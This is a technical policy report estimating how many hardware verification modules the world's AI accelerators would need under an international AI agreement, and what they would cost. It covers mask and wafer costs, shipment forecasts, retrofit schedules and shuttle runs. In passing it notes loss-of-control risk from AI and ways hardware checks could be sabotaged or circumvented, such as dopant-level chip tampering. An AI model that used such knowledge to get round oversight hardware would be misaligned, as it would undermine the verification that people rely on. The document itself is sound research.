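# The number and cost of verification chips for a worldwide fleet of AI accelerators

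## What a verification module is and what determines its cost

A verification module is a device attached to one or more AI accelerators that records or checks what they do, so that their owner can show compliance with an agreement. An accelerator is a chip package built for AI computation in data centers, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. No treaty yet requires such modules, and no factory makes them in quantity. An agreement covering every data-center accelerator in the world would require millions of them. Their cost would depend on the size of the device, how many identical copies each factory makes, and whether one factory can supply everyone.

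### Why states might want a device on each accelerator

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, warns that advanced AI could slip out of human control or make weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Dangers on that scale have led rivals to negotiate before, as in nuclear arms control. But a state that limits its AI development while its rival does not will fall behind, so neither is likely to accept limits unless it can check that the other is keeping them.

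One possible rule is that a frontier model must pass agreed tests before anyone deploys it widely, such as a test of how much it helps a person trying to build a weapon of mass destruction. To check compliance, inspectors must know which models, data and code ran on the other side's hardware. They can concentrate on large data centers and leave small users alone, because the activity that matters uses thousands of accelerators for months at a time.

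Baker and colleagues list six ways to verify compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The other three rely on hardware. Security features inside the accelerator could log its activity, network taps could copy the traffic between accelerators, and analog sensors could measure physical quantities such as power use. A full version of any one of the six could in principle be enough alone, though they expect that a determined state could get around the hardware methods until much more research is done. A module on every accelerator is therefore one option among several, and a lower cost would make it a better one.

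A separate device has two advantages over features inside the accelerator. Engineers can retrofit it to accelerators already in service and design it for security from the beginning. Built-in features offer the closest view of what an accelerator is doing, but they come from suppliers that the other side may not trust. States might also have to replace accelerators whose built-in security proved too weak.

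### Why it matters who makes the chip

The same distrust extends to the module. It contains a guarantee processor, the chip that does the checking and signs the results. If a factory under American control made the guarantee processors for Chinese data centers, Chinese officials would have to worry that the chips leak model weights or trade secrets. If a Chinese factory made them, American officials would have to worry that they certify whatever the operator wants.

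Taking finished chips apart to inspect them gives only limited assurance that no one has tampered with them. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can corrupt a chip by altering the doping (the trace impurities that make silicon conduct) in a few transistors. This leaves the wiring and layout exactly as drawn and is very hard to detect, even with an electron microscope.

The Baochip-1x, a small security chip that Huang (2026) describes in *Baochip-1x*, shows how open a chip can be at present. Huang made it compatible with a non-destructive method of inspecting the silicon and published the source for every part that computes on data. The bus framework, the USB interface and the analog parts remain closed. Huang treats these as wires, because data should pass through them unchanged, but concedes that nobody can definitively rule out a back door in them.

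Rival states could respond by agreeing on one factory and watching it together. They could also each make their own version of the chip and pay the start-up costs twice. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, proposes a design meant to make joint trust unnecessary, with a passive optical splitter on the tap's outgoing fiber. The splitter diverts part of the light to the data center's operator, who can then see and recompute every bit that the tap sends to the inspectors. The inspecting state could then use a processor that only it trusts. This works for devices connected by suitable optical fiber, but not by copper wire. It would still matter who made a chip that is wired into a server board.

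### Three sizes of device

The smallest useful module contains little more than a security or sensor chip. It holds a secret key, takes a measurement or reads a log from the accelerator, and signs the result so that any alteration can be detected. The Baochip-1x, a chip of roughly this scale, measures about 4 mm on a side and has a 350 MHz processor, 4 MiB of permanent memory and 2 MiB of working memory. It also has cryptography hardware, a wire mesh that detects probing, and sensors for electrical interference. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes it on a 22 nm process, and Huang writes that its supply chain could produce millions.

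A module that sits on the accelerator's network link needs a much faster chip, because it has to take in everything the accelerator sends and receives. Modern links run at 800 gigabits per second or more. Cankaya reports that mid-range FPGAs (chips whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture) can compute cryptographic fingerprints of traffic at that speed. The best-known design of this size, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), adds a secure enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering.

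The third kind of device monitors a whole pod, which is a group of accelerators installed and networked as one unit, such as 256 GPUs in 32 servers. It may cost far more than a small chip but still less per accelerator, because all the accelerators in the pod share it. However, it cannot observe traffic that stays inside the pod.

### How a chip is made and paid for

Engineers start from a specification, write a description of the chip's logic, test it in simulation and lay it out as geometric patterns. They usually license some blocks, such as memory or interfaces, from other firms. A mask shop then makes the mask set, a set of plates patterned with the design. The foundry uses the masks to print many copies of the chip, called dies, on a wafer, a disc of silicon that is 300 mm across for most modern digital chips. Machines test the dies on the wafer with electrical probes, saw them apart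 and seal the working ones in packages. Every packaged chip then gets a final test.

AnySilicon's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Cost Breakdown*, a guide from a chip-industry broker, sorts these expenses into two groups. Design, licenses, masks, test development and qualification (tests that show a chip will last) are one-off costs, which the customer pays however many chips the factory makes. Wafers, probing, sawing, packaging and final test recur with every chip and make up the unit cost.

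In the broker's worked example, a $4,000 wafer holds 1,200 dies, of which 80% work, so each good die costs $4.17. Probing adds $0.30, sawing $0.05, packaging $0.60, final test $0.40 and logistics $0.20, for a total of $5.72 per chip. These are illustrative round figures, not taken from any foundry's price list, but they show that packaging and testing can make up nearly a quarter of the cost of a simple chip.

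One-off costs are much larger and harder to estimate. *imec on the Benefits of ASICs and How to Seize Them* (Nenni, 2025) summarizes an estimate by imec, the Belgian chip research institute, of about $40 million for a high-performance 7 nm chip. Spread over nine years at 250,000 chips a year, that is about $18 per chip, compared with a unit price of $50–60. A small guarantee processor doesn't need 7 nm, and a mature node (a manufacturing generation labeled 28 nm or older) lowers both figures.

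Chip designers can also share the one-off cost. Huang had no venture capital for the Baochip-1x, so he put its processor into unused space on a chip that another company, Crossbar, was already designing. One mask set now yields two products, depending on which processor is switched on. But this makes the Baochip-1x dependent on Crossbar's closed parts, which a rival state might find hard to accept.

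### The cost formula

Cost models for chips generally divide the one-off cost by the number of units and add the unit cost. *Mozart* (2025), a proposal for building custom processors out of small standard dies, uses exactly this rule. Verification modules need two additions. Rival states may insist on separate production lines, each with its own one-off cost, and a module includes a casing and somebody's time to install it. This gives:

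**cost per module = (one-off cost × number of separate production lines) / number of modules + chips per module × unit cost + enclosure and installation**

If several accelerators share a device, the cost per accelerator is the result divided by the number of accelerators sharing it. The formula leaves out the running expenses of an agreement, such as inspectors' salaries and the computers that analyze the evidence.

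Suppose the one-off cost in the first term is $20 million, an assumption set at half of imec's 7 nm figure. Spread over 10,000 modules, it adds $2,000 to the cost of each. Over a million modules it adds $20 each, and over ten million only $2. A second production line doubles these amounts, which would be prohibitive for a run of 10,000 but barely noticeable for ten million. Doubling is about right if two states distrust each other so much that each redesigns the chip from scratch. It is somewhat too high if they start from the same published design and repeat only the layout, masks and testing.

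For some chips, one-off costs still matter at high volume. In *NoP Generator*, Zhang and Shen (2026) used software to redesign seven large commercial processors and accelerators as packages of smaller dies, at a volume of one million packages each. Half of the savings over the manufacturers' own arrangements came from lower one-off costs per package. These large chips use advanced nodes, where masks and design work are expensive. *CATCH* (2025), the cost model that both Zhang and Shen and the *Mozart* proposal build on, shows that splitting a system into several different dies can raise costs in short production runs, because each die design needs its own masks. A verification module that uses one chip design everywhere avoids this problem.

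### The reference chip and the number of dies per wafer

Using the same reference chip throughout makes different production arrangements comparable. The chip is a square die 5 mm on a side (25 mm²), somewhat larger than the Baochip-1x at about 16 mm². This size is an assumption, because nobody has published a finished design for a guarantee processor of this kind.

A standard approximation gives the number of dies on a wafer of diameter d when each die has area S:

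**dies per wafer = π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)**

The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. With d = 300 mm and S = 25 mm², the first term is 2,827 and the second is 133, which leaves about 2,690 dies. A wafer would hold about 4,250 chips the size of the Baochip-1x. The largest die that standard lithography can print in one exposure is 858 mm², and about 60 of those fit on a wafer.

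The approximation slightly overestimates the die count because it ignores the lanes left between dies for the saw. Lanes 0.1 mm wide would reduce the count for the reference chip by 4%, to about 2,590.

Yield is the share of dies that work. It falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and improves as a node matures and the factory removes sources of defects. At an assumed yield of 85%, a wafer gives about 2,290 working reference chips.

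That yield is probably cautious. In the simplest model, where defects land at random, an 85% yield for a die of this size implies 0.65 defects per square centimeter. A production line with 0.1 defects per square centimeter would yield more than 97%. Some chips also fail for other reasons, such as running too slowly, so a margin is sensible. The exact yield has little effect on the cost. On the $4,000 wafer in AnySilicon's example, the silicon in a reference chip costs about $1.75 at 85% yield and $2.12 at 70%. Adding the broker's other items to the $1.75 gives a unit cost of about $3.30.

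### What masks cost on mature nodes

A foundry builds a chip in layers, each with its own mask, which works like a stencil. Newer nodes need more masks with finer features. *The dark side of the semiconductor*, an article by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of a mask set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for nodes from 90 nm to 45 nm, above $1 million at 28 nm and above $10 million at 7 nm.

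More exact figures come from scattered sources, and some cover wafers as well as masks. Notes to the podcast episode *Building wafer.space with Tim Ansell* give $200,000–300,000 for a complete production run at SkyWater, an American foundry with an openly documented 130 nm process. *Letter of Intent* (2022), the proposal for the NA60+ particle-physics experiment at CERN, budgets 600,000 Swiss francs (about $600,000 at the time) for an engineering run at 65 nm. Lecture slides by Baas, who teaches chip design at the University of California, Davis, quote AMD's chief technology officer as putting a 28 nm mask set at $2 million in 2016. Going rates among designers in 2026 are about $300,000 at 180 nm, more than $500,000 at 65 nm and more than $1 million at 28 nm.

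| Node | Planning figure for a mask set | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | about $0.3 million | designers' going rate, 2026 |
| 130 nm | $0.2–0.3 million | complete run including wafers, *Building wafer.space with Tim Ansell* |
| 90 nm | hundreds of thousands of dollars | SemiAnalysis |
| 65 nm | $0.5–0.6 million | going rate, 2026; engineering run in *Letter of Intent* |
| 45 nm | hundreds of thousands of dollars | SemiAnalysis |
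| 28 nm | $1–2 million | SemiAnalysis; 2016 figure from Baas |

Older estimates of mask-set costs still circulate, but they can be too high for today. In the 2000s, when these nodes were new, a mask set cost roughly $0.5 million at 130 nm, $1 million at 90 nm and $1.5–2 million at 65 nm. The 65 nm price has since fallen by about two thirds, if CERN's budget is representative. The true fall could be smaller, because a research laboratory may get better terms than a commercial customer.

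The choice of node affects the cost per chip a good deal in a small run. A $0.3 million mask set adds $60 to the cost of each chip in a run of 5,000, and a $2 million set adds $400. In a run of a million, the same sets add 30 cents and $2, so designers can choose a node on other grounds, such as which countries have factories for it.

Masks are only part of the one-off cost. At 7 nm they account for perhaps a quarter of imec's $40 million figure, and design work makes up much of the rest. A chip that fails its first tests may also need new masks, which is a reason to budget for more than one set.

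### What counts as affordable

Cankaya asks that the hardware and its installation cost less than 5% of the price of the computing equipment being monitored, and ideally less than 1%. Elsewhere, Cankaya allows up to 10% but keeps the 1% ideal. These limits are judgments about what companies and governments would accept. A government that believed the dangers described by Baker and colleagues might reasonably pay far more. The 1% target is strict, so an arrangement that meets it is unlikely to be rejected because of its cost.

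Converting the percentage into dollars requires accelerator prices, which Nvidia mostly does not publish. The research group Epoch AI estimates them from Nvidia's revenue, press reports and analysts' figures.

| Accelerator | Estimated price | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (2025) | $10,000–13,000 | $100–130 | $500–650 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 (2025) | $22,000–30,000 | $220–300 | $1,100–1,500 |
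| Nvidia B200, as sold in GB200 systems | $33,000–42,000 | $330–420 | $1,650–2,100 |
| Nvidia B300, as sold in GB300 systems | $38,000–49,000 | $380–490 | $1,900–2,450 |

The ideal is roughly $400–500 per B300. This is a loose estimate, because Epoch AI simply added 10–20% to its range for the B200, a method it calls naive. The estimate also leaves out part of what a buyer pays for the surrounding server and network. Apple reportedly paid $51,000–55,000 per GPU for complete racks, and 1% of that would be $510–550.

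Older and weaker accelerators set a tighter limit. The H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, would leave only $100–130 for a module, and an agreement that included China would have to cover the H20s already there. Much of an accelerator's price is profit. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, so a state that made comparable accelerators for itself at cost might calculate 1% as $64.

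A device shared by many accelerators can cost more. One percent of the price of 256 B300s is about $97,000–125,000, enough to buy equipment that would be too expensive for a single accelerator.

The reference chip costs $3.30, less than 1% of the $400 limit per module, so most of the money could go to the enclosure and the technician who fits it. The one-off cost could exceed the budget, but only for short runs. At $20 million per line, it would use up the whole $400 if states made 50,000 modules on one line, or 100,000 on two. At a million modules, it would add $20 per module with one line and $40 with two.

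## How many modules the world's accelerators would need

The more accelerators there are, the more units states can spread a module's one-off cost across. The world has about 34 million accelerators at the end of 2026, and chipmakers are adding about 16 million a year.

Technicians would have to retrofit modules once to the 34 million accelerators that operators already own. Server makers could install modules in the 16 million new accelerators before shipping them, and a factory would have to supply modules for these every year for as long as the agreement lasted.

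### Earlier estimates

Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that inspectors who want small margins of error may need a sensor or network tap for every data-center AI chip, which means millions of devices. For scale, they cited a forecast that Nvidia would ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024, up from 0.5 million in 2023.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) put the number of high-performance AI chips in the world in the "low-millions". They thought mass-producing sensors for that many chips could take many months or a couple of years.

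The fleet has since outgrown both descriptions. Nvidia alone is on course to ship about 7.7 million accelerators in 2026, nearly four times the upper end of the H100 forecast for 2024. Other companies together will ship even more.

### New accelerators each year

The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecast in *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, about 13% of the world total. This implies worldwide shipments of about 16.3 million, though the total could be anywhere from 15.7 million to 17.0 million because the 13% is rounded.

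A newer forecast from the same firm, *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), leads to almost the same number. It gives figures for 2027 and growth rates from 2026 to 2027, so the 2026 figures can be calculated.

| | 2026 (implied) | 2027 (forecast) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high-end accelerators | 15.8 million | 26.0 million | 64.5% |
| Custom chips, such as TPUs | 7.2 million | 15.3 million | 110.9% |
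| GPUs | 8.5 million | 10.7 million | 25% |
| Nvidia | 7.7 million | 9.1 million | 18.2% |
| Google | 3.4 million | 8.0 million | 134% |

The same firm made both forecasts, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* provides a partial check. It estimates that Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. That makes about 1.3 million over the two quarters. To reach 3.4 million for the year, Google would need another 2.1 million from the first and fourth quarters and from its second supplier, MediaTek, which looks difficult. But if Google's true figure were 2.5 million, the world total would still be about 15 million.

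Another research firm, TrendForce, expects slower growth, with AI server shipments rising 31% in 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). DIGITIMES expects a 56% rise in high-end AI servers, according to Newtalk's *2026年全球AI伺服器出貨 研調估突破250萬台* (2026). The two firms may define AI servers differently. If accelerator shipments grow at the rate DIGITIMES expects for servers, the industry shipped about 10 million accelerators in 2025. TrendForce's rate would then give about 13 million for 2026, which serves as a low case.

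"High-end" in these forecasts means accelerators with high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that large models need. This restriction excludes few AI servers. DIGITIMES expects just over 2.5 million AI servers in 2026, of which 2.37 million will be high-end.

Forecasts for 2028 vary much more. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (January 2026) predicted that custom accelerators would pass 15 million in 2028 and overtake GPUs. If GPU shipments that year are between their 2026 level and 15 million, the total is 24–30 million. DIGITIMES now expects custom chips to pass 15 million a year earlier, in 2027. Its 2027 total would give 26 million in 2028 with no growth, or 43 million with another 64.5% rise. The full range is therefore 24–43 million, though the low end would require the market to shrink from DIGITIMES's 2027 level. Shipments could still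 be held back by shortages of glass fabric, chip substrates, circuit boards and high-bandwidth memory, which DIGITIMES lists as possible bottlenecks.

Sixteen million modules a year, one for each accelerator shipped in 2026, is a reasonable volume for comparing production methods, but it is probably too low for an agreement that takes effect in 2027 or later. Factories would need about 60% more capacity to meet the 2027 forecast of 26 million. The cost of each module would change little, since a $20 million one-off cost adds $1.25 per module at 16 million and $0.77 at 26 million.

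### Accelerators already in the world

Nobody publishes a count of all existing accelerators. Epoch AI estimates sales for the main vendors, often by dividing a company's revenue by the price of its chips. Its figures, with some gaps filled by the same method, add up to about 18 million packages sold by the end of 2025.

| Vendor | Packages sold by end of 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.0 million | 4.3 million H100s and H200s, 2.5 million Blackwells, 1.4 million H20s, about 1.2 million A100s, A800s and H800s, and about 0.6 million for the last two months of 2025 |
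| Google | 4.0 million | about $19 billion spent in 2024 and 2025, at an assumed average of $4,800 each |
| Amazon | 1.9 million | 1.4 million Trainium2s, and between 0.2 and 1 million older chips |
| Huawei | 1.3 million | 0.45 million in 2024 and 0.8 million in 2025 |
| AMD | 0.7 million | revenue divided by estimated prices |
| Cambricon | 0.1 million | company's annual report |
| **Total** | **18.0 million** | |

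The Nvidia and Chinese rows are better supported than some others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed sales of 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwells up to October 2025, excluding China, and Epoch AI's estimates are close to both figures. DIGITIMES's growth rate for 2026 implies that Chinese vendors shipped 0.90 million accelerators in 2025, close to Epoch AI's combined figure of 0.91 million for Huawei and Cambricon. However, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at only 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China.

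Epoch AI first estimated from data center evidence that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2s, but Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The Google row could contain an error of similar size, because TPU prices range from about $2,700 to $12,000 and a modest change in the mix of TPU models would change the count considerably.

Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Applying that range to the whole stock gives 12–27 million packages. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since an overestimate for one vendor may offset an underestimate for another. The count leaves out TPUs sold before 2024 and several smaller product lines, including hundreds of thousands of Meta's own chips. It also includes accelerators that owners have since scrapped. Accelerators last roughly three to six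 years, so owners have probably scrapped some of the million or so A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022.

Adding 2026 shipments brings the central estimate to 34 million accelerators, with low and high cases of 25 million and 44 million. Not all of these are running. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) describes a large inventory of unfinished projects at North American data centers that are short of power. Technicians could fit modules to those accelerators before they start running.

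China probably has about 15% of the world's accelerators. Its own vendors have sold about 3.5 million since the start of 2024, and Nvidia sold it perhaps 1.7 million H20s, A800s and H800s. According to Epoch AI, China's share of computing power is lower, at about 10% since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States, because many of the accelerators in China are relatively weak. Even a weak accelerator needs a module, so China's share of the modules would be larger than its share of computing power.

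### Why computing power is a poor guide to the number of modules

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. For each type of accelerator, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number sold, so the total is not a count of chips.

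Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 about 0.26 times. Fifteen million H100-equivalents could therefore be 6.5 million TPU v7s or 58 million Siyuan 590s. Older chips are also slower. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 215,200 A100s in the third quarter of 2022, which amount to only about 68,000 H100-equivalents. The world's total in H100-equivalents has so far been fairly close to the number of packages, but only because slower and faster chips happened to balance.

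Nvidia has counted GPUs in two ways. Huang's presentation gave sales of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but a note on the slide said that this counted two GPUs per chip. Each Blackwell package contains two large dies, so the 6 million GPUs were 3 million packages. Counted the same way, a rack that Nvidia sells as having 72 GPUs would have 144. If a treaty required one module per GPU without defining "GPU", the parties could disagree by a factor of two about how many modules were needed.

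Computing power also grows faster than the number of accelerators. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. An earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year included the surge of 2023. Unit shipments are growing about 1.6-fold a year, based on DIGITIMES's figures for 2026 and 2027. The rest of the growth comes from faster chips. For example, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose 65% in one quarter of 2026 while their combined computing power doubled, according to *AI chips*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the same combination of more and better chips in the largest AI computing clusters.

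The number of modules needed depends on the number of packages. Applying the 3.3-fold growth rate to the 10 million accelerators shipped in 2025 would give 33 million for 2026, twice the likely figure.

### How the design changes the total

Using one module per accelerator requires the most modules. Server makers often mount four accelerators on a tray, a flat unit that slides into a rack, and a single module could serve all four. The reference volume would then fall from 16 million modules a year to 4 million. However, the shared module might miss data that stays among those four accelerators, just as a device shared by a whole pod might miss data that stays inside the pod.

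Some servers hold eight accelerators. DIGITIMES's forecasts imply an average of 6.7 per high-end server in 2026, so fitting one module per server would take 2.4 million modules a year. The average may fall as TPUs gain market share. DIGITIMES expects 4.65 million AI servers in 2027, more than 40% of them for TPUs. That is at least 1.86 million servers for 8 million TPUs, or about four TPUs each. Baker and colleagues also mention using one sensor per rack, which would take about 220,000 sensors a year for racks of 72 accelerators but give larger margins of error.

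Using several chips in each module can raise the total again. A module might contain three guarantee processors from different makers, so that neither side has to trust a single supplier. Sixteen million modules would then need 48 million chips. With one module per tray, the total would be 12 million chips, still fewer than the 16 million needed to put a single-chip module on every accelerator.

Spares make a smaller difference. Nobody has built the module yet, so its failure rate is unknown and any allowance is a guess. An extra 5% to cover breakages and faulty deliveries would add 800,000 modules a year to the reference volume. If 2% of the modules in service failed each year, a fleet of 34 million would need 680,000 replacements annually. The rate could be higher if modules erase their secret keys when opened, because a false alarm or a careless repair would disable a working module.

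Together, these allowances would raise the reference volume from 16 million to 17.5 million, or by about 9%. The shipment forecast is uncertain by more than that, so the round figure of 16 million is precise enough for comparing costs.

### Exempting small sites

An agreement could exempt sites with only a few accelerators, mainly because such sites are hard to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes data centers with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably fairly easy. It says the difficulty is unclear for sites with 1,000 chips, and that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

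Exempting small sites would hardly change the number of modules, because most accelerators are in large data centers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of them. Epoch AI names Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the four largest owners of AI computing power. Spending is similarly concentrated. According to Evertiq, TrendForce expects nine large technology companies to invest more than $886.7 billion in 2026, with nearly 90% coming from five North American companies. If small sites held 10% of accelerators, which is a guess, exempting them would reduce the reference volume from 16 million to 14.4 million. The exemption would save more on travel and inspections than on modules.

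A high threshold would be risky. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could be used together for one large training run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. The draft treaty considers a threshold as low as 8 H100-equivalents. Because this threshold is measured in computing power, it would exempt fewer chips as chips improve, unless the parties revised it. Eight H100s would reach it, and so would a single tray of four TPU v7s, at about 9 H100-equivalents.

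### Low, central and high cases

The low case below assumes slow growth, one module per tray, and an exemption for small sites. The high case assumes DIGITIMES's 2027 shipment figure and three chips in every module. Neither is a forecast, since the parties would choose the design.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accelerators per year | 13 million | 16 million | 26 million |
| Stock at end of 2026 | 25 million | 34 million | 44 million |
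| Share in exempt sites | 10% | none | none |
| Accelerators per module | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Chips per module | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Spares | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| **Modules per year for new accelerators** | **3.1 million** | **16.8 million** | **28.6 million** |
| **Modules to retrofit the stock** | **5.9 million** | **35.7 million** | **48.4 million** |
| Chips per year for new accelerators | 3.1 million | 16.8 million | 85.8 million |
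| Chips to retrofit the stock | 5.9 million | 35.7 million | 145 million |

The high case needs 28 times as many chips per year as the low case. Uncertainty about the market accounts for only a factor of two. Nearly all the rest comes from the numbers of accelerators and chips per module, which engineers and negotiators can settle in advance. Choosing a design would therefore narrow the range much more than better sales data would.

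### How fast technicians could retrofit the stock

Inspectors would first have to find the accelerators. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. According to the paper, the census should achieve very high coverage fairly easily, partly because export controls already require companies to keep records. By the draft treaty's estimate, locating the large data centers could take days or weeks. The treaty would let the data centers' owners keep the chips in place under monitoring, so the work could be done on site.

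Producing the modules is a tighter constraint. The next table assumes one module per accelerator, a stock of 34 million accelerators, constant shipments of 16 million a year and no spares.

| Length of retrofit | Retrofits per year | Retrofits per day | Modules needed per year, including new accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 34 million | 93,000 | 50 million |
| Two years | 17 million | 47,000 | 33 million |
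| Three years | 11.3 million | 31,000 | 27.3 million |

A one-year retrofit would require three times the factory capacity needed afterwards, and a three-year retrofit 1.7 times. Whether the extra capacity would stand idle after the retrofit depends on accelerator shipments. If they reach 26 million in 2027 and keep growing, new accelerators would soon use most of it. In that case, a one-year retrofit during 2027 would need 60 million modules. With one module per tray and constant shipments, it would need only 12.5 million, less than the reference volume.

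The labor looks manageable. If a technician takes half an hour per module, installing 34 million modules would take 17 million hours, which is a year's work for about 9,400 full-time technicians or three years' work for 3,100. Half an hour is an assumption, and a module that has to go inside a densely packed, liquid-cooled tray could take much longer. Even if every accelerator were out of service for a full day, the owners would lose only 0.3% of a year's computing.

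A slower retrofit could also need fewer modules, because some accelerators would be retired before a technician reached them. About 16 million of the stock were sold in 2026, 10 million in 2025 and 8 million in earlier years. If accelerators last only three years, nearly all of those sold before 2026 will be retired by the end of 2028. Technicians who started with the newest could then skip most of the older ones and make about half as many visits. If accelerators last six years, few would be retired in time. Starting with the newest makes sense in either case, because the accelerators sold in 2026 probably provide more than half of the world's AI computing power. However, up to 18 million older ones would stay unmonitored for as long as two years.

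The longer the modules take to develop, the more accelerators would need retrofitting. Scher and Thiergart thought sensors of this kind were highly feasible within one to three years, and operators would keep installing accelerators without modules in the meantime. Based on DIGITIMES's forecast, the stock would reach about 60 million by the end of 2027, before subtracting retirements. Server makers could make the retrofit easier by leaving space and a connector for a module in new trays, even before the module's design is finished.

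## Shared prototype runs for the first few thousand chips

A shuttle is a production run in which several customers' designs share one mask set and its wafers. Each customer pays for part of the mask area and receives a small number of chips. Shuttles are the cheapest source of guarantee processors for a laboratory test and, at 180 nm, for a pilot in a data center with 10,000 accelerators. At 28 nm, a state would probably do better to buy its own masks for the pilot.

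### How customers share a mask set

A lithography machine exposes a wafer one rectangle at a time and prints the same pattern in each. The rectangle ordinarily holds many copies of one design, but on a shared run, called a shuttle, the operator fills it with different designs. Efabless, an American shuttle operator that closed in 2025, divided each run at the SkyWater foundry into 40 places and sold each place for about $10,000, according to *Building wafer.space with Tim Ansell*.

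The price per chip is high partly because each wafer carries few copies of any one design. A customer with one place gets about 60 chips per 300 mm wafer, one from each rectangle, compared with about 2,690 if the reference chip filled the whole wafer. A customer who needs thousands of chips from a shuttle has to pay for wafers that mostly hold other customers' designs, unless the other customers also want thousands.

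Customers also have to fit the operator's timetable. *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026), from Europractice, a European service that books shuttle places at many foundries, lists eight runs at 28 nm. For the May run, customers had to reserve by January 26 and send their final layout by May 3, and could expect chips around July 26. Orders above 200 dies may take one to three weeks longer. A customer who found a fault within a week of receiving the May run's chips could still book the November run and receive corrected chips around January 31, 2027, a delay of about six months.

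### Current prices

The cheapest supplier of whole chips is wafer.space, a Singapore company that Tim Ansell started in 2025. In *We're live!*, Ansell (2025) first offered 1,000 dies on GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process for $7,000. That price now applies only to early orders. wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 3* lists standard prices of $8,000 for 1,000 dies of 20 mm² and $3,000 for 1,000 dies of 4.9 mm².

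Other services charge far more per chip. Europractice lists prices per square millimeter for several foundries, including X-FAB and IHP, a German research institute with its own production line. *DMT_Fab*, a price list from CMC Microsystems, a Canadian organization that supports chip research, includes a 28 nm design about the size of the Baochip-1x. The table uses standard prices and assumes the 25 mm² reference chip where a service charges by area.

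| Service | Node | What the customer gets | Price | Price per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wafer.space | 180 nm | 1,000 dies of 20 mm² | $8,000 | $8 |
| X-FAB, through Europractice | 180 nm | 50 dies of 25 mm² | €28,150 | €563 |
| IHP, through Europractice | 130 nm | 40 dies of 25 mm² | €112,500 | €2,813 |
| GlobalFoundries, through CMC Microsystems | 28 nm | 100 dies of 16 mm² | $193,004 | $1,930 |

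IHP charges less for designs that the customer publishes. According to IHP, the price for these starts at €1,500 per square millimeter and falls to €1,000 if customers together book enough area. A published 25 mm² design would cost €25,000–37,500. Publishing could suit a guarantee processor, since rival states would want to read the design anyway.

Most of X-FAB's price is for the place on the mask. A second batch of 50 dies costs only €25 per die, which would bring the average down to €294. But X-FAB sells at most 50 extra dies and does not always have them. wafer.space's price is low because it uses an old process and prints enough wafers to give every customer 1,000 dies.

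An $8 chip at 180 nm could not do everything the Baochip-1x does. One bit of working memory typically takes 4–5 square micrometers at this node, so the Baochip-1x's 2 MiB would need about 70–80 mm², several times the area of the whole die. A 180 nm guarantee processor would need to have much less memory or use a separate memory chip, which would need its own protection against tampering. It could still be a capable processor. One customer on the first wafer.space run made a chip that can run Linux and has a controller for external memory.

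Engineers who want to test only part of a design can pay much less. Tiny Tapeout, which puts many small designs on a single die, charges around $300 per design. Europractice sells 1 mm² on a 28 nm TSMC shuttle for €10,609. That area is enough to test a cryptography block or a sensor before paying for a complete chip.

### The closure of Efabless

Shuttle operators are often small companies, and one of the best known, Efabless, failed suddenly. It launched a commercial service in 2021 at $9,750 for 100 packaged chips and shut down in early 2025, less than a month after its executive Michael Wishart had promised "a bright future" (*Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*). The article's sources suggested that an expected grant had not arrived, while Tiny Tapeout (2025), an Efabless customer, says a funding round unexpectedly fell through.

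Tiny Tapeout had three shuttles at different stages when Efabless closed:

| Shuttle | Stage at the closure | Outcome by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TT08 | Chips made, awaiting packaging | Tiny Tapeout received 100 packaged chips and 100 bare dies |
| TT09 | Wafers in SkyWater's factory | Unlikely to be finished |
| TT10 | Open for submissions | Canceled |

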